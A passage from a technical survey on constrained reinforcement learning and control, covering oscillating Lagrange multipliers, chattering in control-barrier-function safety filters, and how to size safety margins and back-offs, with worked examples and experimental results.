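The convergence proof assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy, and that the networks represent their targets exactly. Deep reinforcement learning satisfies neither assumption in general. A strict limit of zero also causes difficulty because predicted cost is never negative, so the target is never below the current multiplier and the multiplier can never fall. In the experiments, the researchers allowed a predicted cost of 0.1, partly to avoid overly cautious policies.

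### Scaling the correction to the slope

The same change in a policy can alter its cost a little or a lot, depending on how steep the cost is at that point. *CSPO* adapts its correction to this slope. It uses the effective multiplier

λ + α·max(0, C − d) / (‖∇C‖² + ε),

where α is between 0 and 1 and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The formula comes from finding the shortest step that would bring the policy back to the limit if the cost were a straight line. The parameter α sets what fraction of that correction to aim for.

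The scaling keeps the second term's pressure on the vehicle the same when the units change. If the designer records the vehicle's speed in units ten times smaller, the limit becomes 30 and both the violation and the gradient grow tenfold, but the pressure does not change. The ordinary multiplier does not adapt to the new units, so oscillation would begin at a k of 0.01 instead of 1. *CSPO* still updates λ by the ordinary rule, so it removes only part of this sensitivity to units.

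Its extra term acts only while the policy is over the limit, so it damps only part of each swing. The correction is also guaranteed to reduce a violation only if the violation exceeds an amount proportional to 1/α. Smaller violations may not shrink until λ rises.

On nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds, *CSPO* finished within the limit every time. The ordinary multiplier and the PID multiplier each exceeded it on four tasks, though sometimes by less than 1. On all four navigation tasks, *CSPO* also had the highest reward among the methods that finished within the limit. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 2,008, compared with 2,798 for the PID multiplier.

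The method returned to safety faster where the cost was flat than where it was steep. On Ant, recovery took an average of 3.6 epochs in the flattest 30% of violations and 5.3 in the steepest 30%. On Humanoid, the averages were 2.3 and 6.2. The researchers intended this difference, because a strong correction on a steep slope would overshoot.

*CSPO* depends on good estimates of the cost gradient, which are hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly. The best α also varies. *CSPO* uses 0.85 for the running robots and 0.3 for navigation, and suggests setting α in proportion to the current violation when a designer does not know what to expect.

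### A multiplier without memory

Yu and colleagues remove the accumulated violation altogether. Their method, SDLA, calculates a new multiplier from each batch of episodes. Between zero and its maximum, the multiplier satisfies

λ = β(C + m − d),

where C is the average cost and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after subtracting λ times their cost. The constant β sets how strongly the multiplier responds. The multiplier changes smoothly as the cost changes, instead of jumping from zero to its maximum.

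If every episode has the same cost, m equals C and the rule becomes λ = β(2C − d). The penalty then begins when the cost reaches half the limit. Starting early is useful, but without an accumulated term the rule doesn't force the cost to settle exactly at the limit. In the speed example, the vehicle settles at 4.68 for β = 0.1 and at 1.82 for β = 10. It reaches 3 only if β is 4/3, which a designer could calculate only by already knowing the correct multiplier. Yu and colleagues prove in general that their method finds the exact optimum only when β matches a value that depends on the optimal multiplier.

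Convergence also requires that the policy and the multiplier not react too strongly to each other. In the speed example, if training finds the best speed for each multiplier before calculating the next one, β must be below 1. The value of β that gives the right speed is therefore too large for stability. Smaller policy updates would avoid this conflict, but the proof covers only problems small enough to list every state in a table.

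SDLA nevertheless tracked the limit well with neural networks. The table compares it with an ordinary multiplier on two running robots at a cost limit of 25.

| Task and method | Updates over the limit | Average overshoot | Average change in λ per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary | 38.7% | 3.25 | 0.0075 |
| Ant, SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 | 0.0865 |
| Walker2d, ordinary | 41.7% | 4.90 | 0.0115 |
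| Walker2d, SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 | 0.1154 |

SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the ordinary multiplier, yet the cost crossed the limit less often. A multiplier that barely moves can still cause oscillation if it moves too late. Some of the drop in violations came from targeting a lower cost, since the final cost on Ant was 19.7 with SDLA and 22.5 with the ordinary multiplier. The rewards were almost equal, at 3,200 and 3,206. A variant that also started its penalty at half the limit but did not adapt to the current average cost exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates.

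The choice of β mattered less here than in the speed example. Final average costs were below 25 for every tested value of 0.1 or more, with rewards between 3,086 and 3,200.

On *HASARD*, SDLA was the only method whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, and it earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. In one setting, it earned more than twice the reward of a PID multiplier at about a quarter of the cost. A better multiplier alone probably does not explain such a large gap. The other methods' results came from archived runs, so other training differences may have contributed. The tests on running robots did not include a PID multiplier.

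### When caution cancels violation

Averages over a whole training run can hide oscillation. Suppose successive vehicles alternate between speeds of 2 and 4. Their average speed is 3, so the run appears to meet its limit, although every second vehicle breaks it. If the reward is 4v, where v is speed, the average reward is the same as at a steady speed of 3.

Theorists call this error cancellation. Most guarantees for multiplier methods concern the weak regret. For cost, this is the sum of C − d over all rounds, so rounds below the limit offset violations. The strong regret sums only the positive terms, max(0, C − d). If the cost alternates between 2 and 4 around a limit of 3, then after 1,000 rounds the weak regret is 0 and the strong regret is 500.

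A guarantee is useful if the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the average per episode then falls towards zero. Efroni and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a multiplier method that updates the policy and multiplier together could achieve this for strong regret. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient algorithm, proving that over K episodes the strong regret for both reward and cost grows no faster than K^0.93. The share of episodes that break the limit by more than any fixed amount therefore goes to zero.

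Halving the average violation that the bound allows takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. The ordinary method's bound on weak regret is proportional to K^0.5, so halving the average it allows takes only four times as many episodes.

Their algorithm adds a reward for randomness in the policy and shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update. Both changes supply the missing friction. With the linear reward in the speed example, shrinking the multiplier at a rate set by τ gives

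s² + kτs + k = 0,

so the swings die out. But the speed settles at 3 + 4τ, or 3.2 for τ = 0.05. Müller and colleagues therefore choose a smaller τ for longer training runs.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They deliberately made reward and safety conflict, because otherwise the constraint was too easy to satisfy. The ordinary method kept oscillating and did better on weak regret, while the new one settled and did better on strong regret. They chose the settings by experiment, because the settings from the proof would have taken very many episodes to show a benefit.

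Müller and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the ordinary method's swings faster but no smaller, while Stooke and colleagues found that a faster multiplier made them smaller. The results probably differ because Müller and colleagues used one rate for both the policy and the multiplier. Raising a shared rate speeds up the whole process, whereas raising only the multiplier's rate increases k.

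### Guarantees for the final policy

Many older proofs cover only a mixture of all the policies from training. To use it, an operator has to store every policy and pick one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the constraint holds only on average over this random choice, so the chosen policy may violate it badly. In the alternating example, the operator would have an even chance of deploying the vehicle that drives at 4.

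A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy itself. Müller and colleagues proved one for any number of constraints, but the number of updates grows as 1/ε^10, where ε is the permitted error. Lu and colleagues reduced this to about 1/ε^3.5 for a method that starts from a good policy and then makes one policy update per multiplier update. Halving the error multiplies the number of updates by about 11, down from 1,024. The comparison is approximate because the earlier result is for fixed-length episodes and the newer one is for discounted problems.

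If training nearly solves the policy problem before each multiplier update, the count falls to about 1/ε², even including the much greater work this requires between updates. Neither result relies on the unrealistic assumption, common in earlier proofs, that episodes can start in any state. The new guarantee covers tabular policies and a simple class of policies built from fixed features, but not general neural networks.

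*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains that slow growth in strong regret guarantees the quality of the mixture of policies but does not directly guarantee the quality of the final policy. A long run of good policies could still end with a bad one. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) pursues both slow growth in strong regret and a last-iterate guarantee, which covers the final policy, by using a safety margin that shrinks as training continues.

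Language models trained under a safety limit can also oscillate around it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that the standard method may fail to settle even when the objective is strongly curved. The paper's remedy is to correct each update with a prediction of the next gradient, which suppresses the rotation between policy and multiplier much as proportional feedback does.

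### When the swings matter

If a policy is trained in simulation and only the final version is deployed, oscillations during training harm nobody. Ray and colleagues wrote that training typically happens mostly or entirely in simulation, but they expected more of it to move into the real world.

The main risk in simulation is that training stops while the policy is over its limit. If the swings never shrink, this happens about half the time. A designer can reduce the risk by saving policies throughout training, measuring their costs and deploying one that meets the limit. The chosen policy then needs to be tested on new episodes. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the average final cost with the ordinary multiplier was never more than 11% over the limit, so oscillation doesn't necessarily ruin the result. It may still waste training time and lower the reward, and a designer who can test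 only a few policies has more reason to suppress it.

When training takes place on real equipment, the machine runs every policy in the sequence, and a cautious round does not repair the damage from a violation. The designer should therefore measure strong regret, which in the speed example is the accumulated excess. Proportional feedback cut it from 0.92 to 0.41. This total is a reasonable guide if the harm is gradual wear, but the size of the worst overshoot matters more if one large violation could destroy the machine.

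None of these multiplier rules is safe enough to protect such a machine on its own. SDLA exceeded the limit in 6.7% of updates on its better task, and ADRC's lowest rate in the comparison of base algorithms was 29%. Müller and colleagues note that a method that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot avoid some violations, because it can only learn that an action is unsafe by trying it. Training on real equipment therefore needs prior knowledge, such as a safe starting policy with a barrier penalty, or a model good enough to build a safety filter.

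## Chattering at the edge of the safe set during operation

Chattering is rapid switching of the control signal near the edge of the safe set. It typically happens when a policy keeps steering a machine towards the edge and a safety filter keeps turning it back. Each correction moves the machine to a state where the policy's next action is safe again, so the cycle repeats, often many times a second.

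A single fixed policy can chatter within one run, whereas multiplier oscillation occurs across successive policies during training. Sensor noise also makes control signals jitter, but it does so wherever the machine is, and chattering can occur without any noise. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) reports chattering in a simulation where the filter's model was almost exact. The rapid switching is a side effect of the safety filter, but sliding-mode control, an established technique, uses such switching deliberately. The designer picks a surface in state space and a control that pushes the system towards it from both sides, so rapid switching holds the system there.

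Chattering wears out motors and can also lead to a safety violation. A safety filter's guarantee depends on a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers may not have allowed for such rapid commands when they fitted the model, so the true error may exceed the bound.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters describe the safe set with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control action. Then h changes at the rate

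L_f h + L_g h · u.

L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no control, and L_g h is the extra change per unit of control. The filter enforces

L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all.

If the policy proposes an action p, the filter applies the closest action that meets this requirement. For a single constraint and no limits on the action, there is a formula for the result, which Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, derive for p = 0. In the general case, let

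q = L_f h + L_g h · p + a·h.

If q is zero or more, the proposal stands. Otherwise the filter applies

u = p − q·(L_g h)ᵀ / ‖L_g h‖².

This is the same kind of projection that makes gradients vanish in training. The size of the correction is |q| / ‖L_g h‖, where |q| is the shortfall and ‖L_g h‖ measures the control's influence on h. If |q| = 1, the correction is 1 when ‖L_g h‖ = 1 and 100 when ‖L_g h‖ = 0.01. As ‖L_g h‖ goes to zero, the correction grows without bound unless the shortfall shrinks at least as fast.

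### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle at position x moves at speed u towards a wall at 1. Take h to be the gap, 1 − x. Since L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1, the filter's requirement becomes

u ≤ a(1 − x).

If the filter acted continuously, the gap would shrink exponentially and the vehicle would never reach the wall, however large a was. But real controllers hold each action for a short time. With steps of 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1a while the filter sets the speed. The table uses a starting gap of 0.06 and a policy that always proposes a speed of 1.

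| a | Speed at each of four steps | Gap after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, 0.038 | 0.03, 0.015, 0.0075, 0.0038 |
| 15 | 0.9, −0.45, 0.225, −0.113 | −0.03, 0.015, −0.0075, 0.0038 |
| 25 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −0.04, 0.06, −0.04, 0.06 |

With a = 5, the gap between the vehicle and the wall halves at each step. With a = 15, the vehicle overshoots the wall by 0.03, which is a violation, and its oscillations then die out. With a = 25, it oscillates forever.

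The product of a and the step length determines which of these happens. If the product is at most 1, the vehicle never crosses the wall. If it is between 1 and 2, the vehicle crosses but then settles, and above 2 the vehicle does not settle. A smaller a is therefore safer, but it makes the filter start slowing the vehicle earlier, at a gap of 0.2 for a = 5 compared with 0.067 for a = 15.

### Where the control has no immediate effect

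Most machines can't change speed instantly, so a more realistic model lets the policy choose the acceleration. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) studies a vehicle with position x and velocity v that must keep x² + v² at or below 1. With h = 1 − x² − v², L_g h is −2v, which is zero whenever the vehicle is at rest. The difficult point is x = 1, v = 0, where the vehicle is at rest on the edge of the safe set.

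Suppose a = 1 and the policy proposes no acceleration. On the edge near this point, the filter brakes at a rate of almost 1 if v is slightly positive and does nothing if v is slightly negative. The correction jumps but stays bounded, because the shortfall shrinks along with L_g h. In a variant where v² multiplies the effect of the control, the correction needed on the edge is about 100 at v = 0.1 and 10,000 at v = 0.01.

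Alyaseen and colleagues prove that the points on the edge where the filter's output can jump depend only on the safe set, not on the barrier function that describes it or the choice of a. If the correction is unbounded, no bounded controller can meet the filter's requirement, so retuning the filter will not help. If the correction jumps but stays bounded, a continuous safe controller may still exist.

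The filter has the opposite problem where L_g h is exactly zero. The action then drops out of the requirement, so the filter lets every proposal through. In continuous time this may last only an instant, but a sampled controller applies the proposal for a whole step. Suppose the vehicle is at rest at x = 1 and the policy always proposes an acceleration of 2. With steps of 0.1 seconds, only accelerations between about −1 and 0 would keep the vehicle in the safe set at the next step, but the filter allows the proposed 2. Over the first four steps, it applies accelerations of 2, −1.16, −1.36 and 2. The vehicle leaves the safe set at the first step, and the filter's corrections to bring it back produce the chattering.

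Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...*, showed chattering on a real Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadrotor. The filter was meant to keep the falling drone from hitting the floor. The proposed thrust was always 5% below the thrust needed to hover. Near the states where L_g h is zero, the filtered thrust swung rapidly between 14% below and 37% above the hovering level, and the drone left its safe set.

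They tested three remedies in simulation and on the drone:

- **A backup controller.** The filter gives more weight to a known safe action as L_g h gets smaller. In flight, this cut the range of the chattering to between 0.16% below and 2% above the hovering thrust, and the drone stayed in the safe set.
- **A rotated safe set.** Turning the set by 30 degrees in the plane of position and velocity moved the problem states away from where the drone came to rest. The flight showed no chattering or violations.
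- **Flat boundaries.** Five straight edges, none of them with L_g h equal to zero, replaced the curved one. The drone did not chatter. It briefly left the new, smaller set but stayed inside the original one.

Straight edges excluded a large part of the original safe set. Choosing a useful rotation requires knowing where L_g h is zero, which can take too much computation for a complicated machine. The backup controller avoids that calculation, but someone has to design one that can bring the machine back to states where the filter works.

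*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) shows why states where L_g h is zero are so common. If the control always acts in the same direction in state space, as an accelerator acts only on velocity, a bounded safe set with one smooth barrier function will contain such states. The paper's remedy is to use two barrier functions whose safe sets overlap. L_g h is zero in different states for each function, so at least one of them always constrains the action.

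On a real quadrotor whose controller was following an unsafe path, a filter with one barrier function oscillated and the drone left the safe set, while a filter with two barrier functions kept it inside. The researchers' settings for the two-function filter also kept the drone further from the edge than in simulation, so the extra distance may explain some of the filter's success.

### When the filtered control is Lipschitz

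The standard safety proof for barrier functions assumes that the filtered control is Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than some fixed multiple K of the change in the state. Xu and colleagues prove that the filter's output is locally Lipschitz if four conditions hold:

- f and g are locally Lipschitz
- the derivatives of h are too
- the action has no upper or lower limit
- L_g h is never zero.

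The result is for p = 0, but it carries over to a learned policy if the policy is itself Lipschitz.

A smooth barrier function around a bounded safe set can't meet the last condition everywhere, because its slope, and hence L_g h, is zero at its highest point inside the set. This point is harmless because h is positive there and the filter doesn't need to act. The filter's output can fail to be Lipschitz only where L_g h and L_f h + a·h are both zero, as they are for the vehicle at rest on the edge. Alyaseen and colleagues therefore weaken the condition to require only that, on the edge of the safe set, the machine's own motion carries it inwards wherever L_g h is zero.

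A sampled controller can chatter even when the Lipschitz property holds. The wall filter satisfies every condition, with K = a, but it still moves the vehicle back and forth forever when a = 25 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. To prevent chattering, K also has to be small compared with the sampling rate.

### Commands that take effect late

With a delay, a filter responds to a state the machine has already left. Suppose each command in the wall example takes effect one step late. With a = 5, a vehicle approaching at speed 1 reaches gaps of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.05, though the same filter was safe without the delay. Lowering a to 2.5 removes the overshoot.

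Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, handle delays the filter's designer does not know exactly. They assume that the machine will hold the chosen action for several steps, and they apply the safety requirement at the end of that horizon. They simulated a vehicle with a one-step delay, a target position of 5 and a speed limit of 0.5. The vehicle broke its limits with a one-step horizon but not with a three-step horizon.

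In the wall example, a horizon of n steps has the same effect as dividing a by n. With the setting used in that simulation, a would be 4 for a one-step horizon and 1.33 for three steps, which is on the safe side of 2.5. The longer horizon works here because it slows the vehicle earlier.

A horizon that is long enough for one machine may be too short for another. In a simulation of an aircraft with two rotors, the filter did not account for the time the aircraft needed to tilt. Horizons of 8 steps were too short, but horizons of 20 steps for horizontal motion and 80 for vertical motion kept the aircraft within its limits. The method covers linear models, and Paredes Salazar and colleagues have not yet tested it on a real machine.

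### Several constraints at once

A filter with several constraints may chatter if it enforces only the nearest one. Suppose the vehicle is approaching the corner between two walls, with a = 5 and a proposed speed of 1 towards each. It is 0.10 from the first wall and 0.12 from the second. The filter slows it towards the first wall but lets it continue at full speed towards the second, which leaves gaps of 0.05 and 0.02. The second wall is now nearer, so the filter slows the vehicle towards that wall and lets it return to full speed towards the first. The next gaps are −0.05 and 0.01, which means the vehicle has hit the first wall. Enforcing both limits together would have halved both gaps at each step.

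*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) proves that enforcing only the active constraints is generally unsafe when the machine's dynamics have jumps, as they do with dry friction, even if the controller acts continuously. The paper's alternative includes every constraint but relaxes the inactive ones enough to avoid needless caution. The resulting control is continuous wherever the dynamics are.

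Including every constraint can leave the filter with no permitted action. Suppose the vehicle is 0.02 from the wall while another vehicle is 0.02 behind it and approaching at 0.5. With a = 5, the wall constraint requires a speed of at most 0.1, and the constraint for the following vehicle requires at least 0.4. Even when a permitted action exists, several constraints together can make the filtered control non-Lipschitz, as Wu, Liu and Jiang (2024) note in *Constructive Safety Control*. They reshape the set of permitted actions to prevent this and test the method on a vehicle taking off vertically in narrow spaces. Their proof assumes that the unsafe regions do not overlap.

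### When the best control switches forever

Some rapid switching is optimal. In the early 1960s, the control theorist A. T. Fuller studied how to bring an object to rest at a target when its acceleration must stay between −1 and 1. The goal is to minimise the squared distance from the target, added up over time. The optimal control uses full acceleration in one direction or the other and switches infinitely many times before the object comes to rest. Each interval between switches is about 24% as long as the one before, so the sequence takes a finite time.

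Fuller's problem has no safety limit on the state, but in 1980 H. M. Robbins found a similar effect in a problem with such a limit. In his problem, the control acts only on the third derivative of the limited quantity, and the best path touches the limit infinitely often within a finite time.

In such problems, smoother control always performs slightly worse. But the optimal swings shrink quickly, unlike those of the vehicle with a = 25, which stay the same size. A sampled controller can also switch at most once per step, so it can only approximate the optimal pattern.

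### Getting stuck at the edge

A filter can also stop a machine on the edge of the safe set, far from its goal. The control signal is then constant, so smoothing it won't help.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) analyses a controller that treats safety as a hard constraint and progress towards a goal as a soft one. The weight p sets the penalty for a lack of progress. In one example, the system drifts towards a goal at (0, 0), and a round obstacle of radius 2 sits at (0, 4). A system that starts directly behind the obstacle stops at (0, 6), because the drift pulls it towards the goal at a speed of 6 and the safety correction pushes it away at the same speed. All the other simulated paths went round the obstacle.

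Changing p does not remove this stopping point. In another example, the simulated paths ended at two unwanted points on the edge for p = 0.1, and at unwanted points inside the safe set for p = 1 and p = 10. Tan and Dimarogonas modify the controller so that it corrects a separately designed control law. They prove that this removes all unwanted stopping points inside the safe set, but only some of those on its edge.

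### Looking further ahead

A predictive safety filter, like the one in the figure-of-eight tests, checks each action against a model of the machine. The standard version makes the smallest possible correction to the next action, so it may let the machine get very close to the edge and then have to correct it sharply. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead minimise the corrections over the next M steps:

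Σ w_j · ‖policy's action at step j − applied action at step j‖², for j = 0 to M − 1.

The filter simulates the policy on its model to predict what the policy will propose. The weights w_j fall by 15% per step because later predictions are less reliable. The safety constraints do not change, so the filter keeps its original guarantee.

In the wall example, with equal weights, this is the same as setting a = 10/M. If the filter looks one step ahead, it allows any speed that does not take the vehicle across the wall at the next step. If it looks ten steps ahead, a = 1, so it starts to slow the vehicle at a gap of 1.

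In tests, a Crazyflie 2.0 drone tried to fly 1.5 metres to each side of a central point, while the filter was meant to keep it within 0.75 metres. Looking ten steps ahead cut the average swing near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The tests also included a rate penalty, which is a penalty on every change in the command. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

| Filter | Total rate of change of the command (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected |
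|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| One step | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with rate penalty | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

The ten-step filter intervened more often than the one-step filter, but more gently. It also did better than the rate penalty on every measure, though the researchers used only one penalty setting.

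A more basic drawback of the rate penalty is that it acts even when the system is safe. In a simulation where a cart followed a safe but rapidly changing path, the penalty pulled the cart well off the path, while the other filters did not intervene.

The flights used a classical controller, and the researchers tested learned policies, trained with PPO and SAC, only in simulation. The ten-step filter reduced chattering there too. It took about 60% longer to compute than the one-step filter, while the rate penalty took 45% longer. The ten-step filter also needs to query the controller, so it doesn't suit a machine that a person is steering.

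### Hysteresis, blending and faster sampling

A simpler filter has only two modes. In the wall example, it could pass the policy's speed of 1 unless the next step would cross the wall, in which case it would command a backup speed of −1. This filter never lets the vehicle cross, but it chatters constantly. The table shows three changes to it, each with a starting gap of 0.05.

| Change to the filter | Gap in the long run | Reversals of the command |
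|---|---|---|
| None | Alternates between 0.05 and 0.15 | Every step, 10 per second |
| Hysteresis: keep the backup speed until the gap reaches 0.5 | Moves between 0.05 and 0.55 | Every five steps, 2 per second |
| Blending: shift gradually to the backup speed over the last 0.4 | Settles at 0.2 | None |
| Faster sampling: steps of 0.01 seconds | Alternates between 0 and 0.01 | Every step, 100 per second |

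Hysteresis makes the switching slower but the swings larger. It suits a machine that can tolerate slow swings but not frequent reversals.

Blending removes the switching but keeps the vehicle away from the wall. The blending zone also has to be wide enough for the sampling rate. In this example, a zone narrower than 0.1 would bring the chattering back. The backup remedy that Brunke and colleagues flew is a form of blending. Before the safety requirement applies, it gives

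u = (p + k·p_safe) / (1 + k), with k = r / ‖L_g h‖²,

where p_safe is the backup action and r is a weight. With r = 1, the two actions count equally where L_g h has length 1, and the backup action gets 99% of the weight where L_g h has length 0.1.

Smoothing the command after the filter is riskier, because it can delay an emergency correction. Suppose smoothing limits the change in speed to 0.4 per step. If the vehicle is travelling at 1 with a gap of 0.05, the filter commands −1, but smoothing only reduces the speed to 0.6, and the vehicle crosses the wall.

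Faster sampling made the two-mode filter's swings smaller but more frequent. It works much better for a filter whose output changes gradually. With a = 25, each 0.01-second step shrinks the gap by a quarter, and the chattering disappears. Faster sampling does not reliably help where L_g h is zero. In the two-barrier study, the filter with one barrier function still chattered in simulation at 10,000 updates per second.

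The same study gives an upper bound on the step length:

Δt ≤ (1/L) · ln(1 + m·L / V).

V is the highest speed at which the state can change, and L measures how strongly the dynamics depend on the state. The number m is how far the state may move between updates, which is

m = a·d / (K·M),

where d is the amount by which the designer tightens the safe set, K is the Lipschitz constant of the filtered control, and M is now the largest length of L_g h. With two barrier functions, 10,000 updates per second required tightening them by only 0.0002 and 0.0007. With one, the chattering made K so large that no amount of tightening was enough.

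In the wall example, K = a and M = 1, so m equals d. Since L is also zero, the bound becomes Δt ≤ d/V. At a top speed of 1, the vehicle can cover a distance of 0.1 in a 0.1-second step, so it needs a margin of 0.1. With a = 25, this margin would keep the vehicle off the wall, but its speed would still alternate between 1 and −1.

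## What safety margins cost and how to size them

A safety margin is the distance a designer deliberately keeps between the intended operating point and the true limit. It leaves room for errors in the sensors, the estimated cost, the simulator or the timing of control steps. The price is lost reward. If the true limit is d and the designer trains with d − m instead, the best achievable reward falls by about

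λ·m,

the multiplier times the margin.

In the speed example, a vehicle that drives at 3 − m scores 21 − 4m − m², so it loses 4m + m². For m = 0.1 the loss is 0.41, close to the multiplier's estimate of 0.4. For m = 1 the loss is 5, while the multiplier's estimate is 4, because each equal increase in the margin lowers the score by more than the previous one.

For unrestricted policies, a margin of m reduces the best achievable reward by at least λm, because that reward is a concave function of the limit. If some policy leaves room c under the limit and earns r less than the optimal policy, mixing the two can keep a margin of m while losing at most r·m/c. For example, driving at 2 leaves room 1 and earns 5 less, so a margin of 0.1 reduces reward by between 0.4 and 0.5. The margin can't exceed the most room that any policy can leave under the limit.

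Some margins don't reduce reward at all. With a speed limit of 6, the vehicle drives at 5 anyway, so any margin up to 1 changes nothing. Margins also reduce reward only slightly where the frontier between reward and cost is nearly flat.

### Sizing a margin for a known error

Suppose the vehicle's speed differs from its target by a random error at each step, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 0.1. If it aims at 3, it is over the limit half the time. To lower that rate, it needs a margin of

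m = z·σ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with the chosen probability.

| Share of steps over the limit | z | Margin | Reward lost | Share of reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 6.3% |

Halving the speed controller's error halves the required margin. With σ = 0.05, a 5% violation rate needs a margin of only 0.08, which lowers the reward by 0.34 per step. The better controller would therefore add about 0.35 per step compared with the current one.

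Cutting the violation rate fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, less than doubles the margin because the normal distribution has thin tails. If the designer knows only the standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a safe margin of σ√((1 − δ)/δ) for a violation rate δ. That is 0.44 for a 5% rate and 3.16 for a 0.1% rate. The second margin is larger than the speed limit, so the vehicle could not drive at all. The margin therefore depends as much on the shape of the error's tail as on its standard deviation.

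A constant error requires extra margin. If the speedometer also reads 0.1 too low, the margin for a 5% rate rises from 0.16 to 0.26.

Designers can choose a target violation rate based on the harm a violation does. Suppose the designer judges that each step over the limit does harm equal to P units of reward. The best margin is the one where widening it slightly would lose as much reward as it saves in harm. For P = 10, that margin is 0.21, with violations on 1.8% of steps. For P = 100, it is 0.30, with violations on 0.14%. If P is below about 1, no margin is worth having.

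When a limit applies to average cost, the margin has to cover the error in the estimated average. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, the margin at a 5% risk is about 4.1 for an average over 100 episodes and 1.3 for 1,000 episodes.

### Back-offs, tightening and chance constraints

Process engineers arrived at the same rule. The most profitable operating point of a chemical plant usually lies on an active constraint, such as a maximum temperature, and disturbances then push the plant past that limit. Engineers therefore move the target inwards by a distance called the back-off, and use the constraint's multiplier to estimate how much profit this loses.

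Write the constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the plant. With a back-off b it becomes

g(x) + b ≤ 0.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, take a first value of b from simulated runs:

b = (the 1 − δ quantile of g) − (the mean of g).

Suppose a run exceeds the safety limit when g is positive. If the mean of g is −b, only a share δ of runs exceeds the limit when the margin b equals the 1 − δ quantile of g's deviation from its mean. If g is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then b = zσ, where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution.

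Robust predictive control uses a stricter version. A predictive controller plans several steps ahead with a model, applies the first action and then plans again. Its errors accumulate over the plan, so the back-off has to grow with the number of steps ahead. If each step adds an error of at most w and feedback shrinks the existing error by a factor f, the back-off for step k is

b_k = w(1 + f + f² + … + f^(k−1)).

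With w = 0.05 and f = 0.5, the back-offs one, two and three steps ahead are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, and they never exceed 0.1. Without feedback (f = 1), the back-off ten steps ahead is 0.5. A designer who ignores feedback therefore sets a much larger margin than necessary. This is one reason methods that allow for random errors usually take their back-offs from simulations with the controller running. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) applies this practice to learned policies.

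A chance constraint states the goal directly. It requires

P(g_j(x_t) ≤ 0 for every constraint j and every step t) ≥ 1 − α,

so α is the permitted share of runs with any violation. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits this joint requirement into separate ones and gives each its own back-off. The split is safe but can be wasteful. If the vehicle drives for 100 steps and α is 5%, an equal split allows each step 0.05%, which needs a margin of 0.33. But if the speed error is the same throughout a run, 0.16 is enough.

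### Back-offs in reinforcement learning

Petsagkourakis and colleagues avoid the split by checking whole runs. They train a policy without back-offs and compute initial back-offs from its simulated runs. They then rescale the back-offs, retrain the policy and simulate again, until the share of runs without any violation is just high enough. To allow for luck in the simulations, they use a lower confidence bound on that share. By the same calculation, a designer who wants 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs break a limit needs 459 simulated runs without a violation, or 4,603 for at most 0.1%.

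The test case was a simulated bioreactor in which bacteria make a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and the inflow of nitrate, with one limit on nitrate and one on the ratio of pigment to biomass. Adding back-offs reduced the share of runs that broke a limit from almost half to none, and lowered the final pigment concentration by about 2%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

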